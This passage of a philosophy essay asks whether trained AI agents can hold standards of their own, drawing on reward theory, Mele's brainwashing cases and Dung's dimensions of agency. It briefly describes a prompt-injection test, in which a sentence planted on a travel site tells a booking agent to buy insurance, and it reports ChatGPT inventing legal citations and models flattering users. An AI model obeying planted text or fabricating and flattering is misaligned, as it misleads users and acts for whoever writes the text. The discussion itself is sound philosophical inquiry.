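The alarm cannot be more reasoning, because the agent's reasoning may have gone wrong, and any reasoning used to check it would need its own check. Sarma compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its software hangs, except that an agent's alarm has to be part of the agent.

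The second step is largely right about rewards. Suppose an agent ranks an honest answer that pleases the user first, an honest answer that annoys the user second, and a lie last. If honesty has absolute priority, any gamble between the pleasing answer and the lie is worse than the annoying answer, however small the chance of the lie. This violates the continuity axiom of Bowling and colleagues, which requires some such gamble to be exactly as good as the annoying answer, so no Markov reward expresses the preference exactly.

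In Sarma's example, accuracy is worth 100 points, and the system gives it up as soon as doing so brings 101 points of user satisfaction. If a reply can never earn more than 10 points for satisfaction, the system never makes that trade. Sarma would say that it merely has a strong preference, since it would give up accuracy if satisfaction earned enough points.

The argument fails at the third step, which treats a trained policy as though it were the process that trained it. Suppose developers give the corridor agent a penalty of 1,000 for entering a pit, and it learns never to enter one. They freeze the policy, then put a prize worth 10,000 on the far side of a pit. Crossing would now earn a net reward of 9,000. But the frozen policy doesn't add up rewards, so the agent may well stay where it is even though the reward function favors crossing.

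The example shows that one can't infer how a policy treats trade-offs from its having been trained on a single number. Because the refusal is only a habit, it isn't evidence that the agent responds to norms.

Sarma's own defence of human beings supports the same point. People are products of natural selection, which favours reproductive success, so an opponent could argue that we can't respond to norms either. Sarma answers that selection produced *adaptation-executors*, whose mechanisms follow their own logic and don't track fitness as they operate. Turner says much the same about trained networks and reward. If the answer works for brains, Sarma needs a further reason why it doesn't work for networks. That reason can't be that maximisation determines everything networks do, because that is the point in dispute.

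Sarma also cites how language models behave. In a 2023 court case, lawyers submitted citations that ChatGPT had invented and had assured them were real. Language models also agree with users' false statements and give in to prompts designed to get round their refusals. But people flatter, bluff and give in to pressure too. Sarma regards these as failures to use a capacity that people have, while treating similar failures in language models as proof that the capacity is missing, and the failures alone can't support both conclusions.

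Even if the argument succeeded, it would show little about whether a standard is the agent's own. A shopper who prefers butter, but would buy margarine if butter cost ten times as much, still has a preference of his own. Some kinds of moral commitment may require refusing any trade-off, but people would compromise on most of the standards by which they judge their own actions if enough were at stake.

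### The argument from origin

All these conditions concern what an agent is like now. Someone might object that they overlook where its standards came from:

1. The developers caused a trained agent to have whatever standards it has.
2. A standard that someone or something else caused an agent to have is not the agent's own.
3. So a trained agent has no standards of its own.

The second premise would also mean that people have no standards of their own, because evolution and upbringing gave us ours. Dung holds that an account of agency should be *origin-neutral*, at least to begin with, so that it doesn't exclude artificial agents before anyone has examined them. He allows that investigation could still show that origin matters.

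A more careful opponent would object only to deliberate causes. Evolution had no plans for us, whereas developers choose data and rewards to get a certain kind of agent. Parents are a problem for this version too, since they also try to give their children certain values. But some deliberate influences seem to make a person's values less her own.

The philosopher Alfred Mele described such a case in 1995. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher, and her colleague Beth is talented but more relaxed. Their dean has Beth secretly brainwashed, so that she wakes up with Ann's values and gladly endorses them. Her new standards don't seem to be her own, at least at first, although they are just like Ann's. This is a difficulty for Frankfurt's view, because the brainwashing also produced Beth's endorsement.

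Beth's new values seem foreign to her. The loss of her earlier values, and the lack of any chance to assess the new ones, explain this better than the dean's deliberate intention does. If a lightning strike had changed her brain in exactly the same way, her new values would seem just as foreign.

In a later case of Mele's, a goddess assembles a human embryo in a deterministic universe, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up in the ordinary way and thinks about his values as much as anyone does. Mele uses the case to examine free will, and philosophers disagree about whether Ernie acts freely. But suppose a second man's embryo formed by chance, with the same atoms in the same places, and he went on to lead the same life. The two men's thinking would be identical, so it is hard to see how a standard could be one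 man's own and not the other's. Someone who thinks determinism rules out freedom can say that neither man is free, but that still treats them alike.

Training from scratch is more like Ernie's case than Beth's, because a network with random weights has no earlier values for training to replace. The important difference is that Ernie can assess his standards and the mouse can't. Retraining a system that could assess its ends would be more like what happened to Beth, particularly if the change bypassed that ability.

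The objection to deliberate design also implies, oddly, that developers who succeed in giving a system good standards prevent those standards from being its own, while standards the system acquires by mistake could still be its own. If one system came to care about honesty because its developers wanted it to, and another came to care about corners by accident, only the second system's standard could be its own.

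Unlike parents, developers can retrain the agent whenever they choose. Its standard is therefore insecure, because it lasts only as long as they allow, and the agent isn't fully independent. But this follows from who controls the agent now, and would be equally true of an agent that formed by chance and later came under someone's control.

### Taking on someone else's goal

A user asks an agent built on a language model to book the cheapest Friday flight to Lisbon. The user supplies this goal in words, after training has finished, and can change it a minute later. If the agent picks a Saturday flight, notices the mistake and changes the booking, the instruction is guiding its behaviour, just as a shopping list written by his wife guides what a man buys.

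Two standards apply here, the user's instruction and a standing tendency, acquired in training, to do what users ask. Replacing "Lisbon" with "Porto" in the instruction doesn't change that tendency. So the instruction might be only briefly the agent's, borrowed from the user, while the tendency is a better candidate for a standard of the agent's own.

People are in a similar position at work. A saleswoman whose employer sets her a target may adopt it because she believes in the product, likes her colleagues, or needs the salary. In each case the employer chose the target, but it could be hers because she took it on for her own reasons and would question it if those reasons failed. If she learned that the product was injuring customers, she could argue with her manager or resign.

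Developers can look at what an agent does when following an instruction literally would defeat the user's purpose. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight and mentions that she is going to a wedding, but the cheapest flight lands after the ceremony. An agent that books it anyway is following the literal instruction, while one that points out the problem is acting by a broader standard, such as what the user is trying to achieve.

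Next, the developers could plant a sentence on a travel website telling the agent to buy insurance. If the agent obeys any order it reads, it has no settled standard for whose instructions count. If it ignores the planted sentence, it has at least a rule about this, though the rule may be only a reflex produced by training. Fleig-Goldstein reports Millière's criticism that current training produces only "shallow alignment", which leaves systems vulnerable to prompts that set one norm against another, such as honesty against harmlessness. If Millière is right, these systems have several trained tendencies but lack a stable way to decide between them.

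### Five cases

The four conditions give different results for different systems:

| Case | Has to keep itself going | Catches its own failures | Can endorse or revise its ends | Has norms it will not trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Corrects the temperature, but draws no line between normal operation and failure | No | No |
| Corridor agent, still learning | No | Yes, by the reward it receives | No | No |
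| The same agent's frozen policy | No | No | No | At most a fixed habit |
| Language-model agent booking a flight | No | Often, by checking the result against the instruction | It can question an instruction, but whether it can revise its standing tendencies is uncertain | Uncertain |
| Saleswoman with a target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably some, such as not lying to customers |

The corridor agent met only one condition, and once frozen it no longer meets that one. Some frozen policies would do better, such as the network that learned to change levers after a run of zeros.

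Only the saleswoman meets all four conditions, but her *target* doesn't. Meeting it does nothing directly to keep her alive, and she would give it up for a better job. If a standard had to meet all four conditions to be an agent's own, the target could never be hers, however sincerely she adopted it. It is hers because she holds herself to it and would stand by it after thinking it over. Self-monitoring and endorsement are therefore the most important conditions, because self-monitoring locates the standard in her and endorsement gives it authority.

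Enactivists will object that she can do these things only because she is a living being to whom things matter. That may be true of everyone who has endorsed anything so far, but showing that it must be true of any endorser requires an argument from the nature of endorsement, which the regress about boundaries doesn't provide.

### Where the answer is a matter of degree

The table makes the differences look sharper than they are. Dung describes agency by five dimensions, each of which comes in degrees:

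- *Goal-directedness* is seeking out certain states and maintaining them despite disturbances. At a higher level, a system works out which actions lead to which outcomes and how valuable those outcomes are.
- *Autonomy* is being able to act without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- *Efficacy* is being able to affect the world without help.
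- *Planning* is making choices that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, which involves beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another, without qualification, only if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked overall. For example, a program that plays a video game acts continuously without prompting, while ChatGPT in its basic form waits for a message, but a language model may be better at reflecting on reasons.

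Some of the five dimensions don't affect whether a standard is the agent's own. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have very little efficacy in Dung's sense, but their standards are as much their own as anyone's. Waiting for a prompt also seems irrelevant, because a doctor who treats only the patients who come to her can still have standards of her own. A long planning horizon helps an agent meet standards, whether or not they are its own.

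The higher level of autonomy matters more. Dung requires a highly autonomous system to be able to develop goals that its designer didn't deliberately give it. This requirement is in tension with his view that every dimension is neutral about origin, because applying it requires knowing what the designer intended. But he requires only the *ability* to develop new goals. A system could have that ability and still keep the goals it was given, as an adult may keep her parents' values after seriously considering others.

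Intentionality comes closest to what the saleswoman has and the mouse lacks, and it too can be partial. A system might reflect on which flight to book but never on whether to do what users ask. It might question particular instructions but be unable to change the tendencies that determine which ones it questions. People also have standards they have never examined, and some they couldn't give up if they tried. An agent's standards can therefore be its own to different degrees, depending on which it can examine and whether it would act differently if it judged them inadequate.
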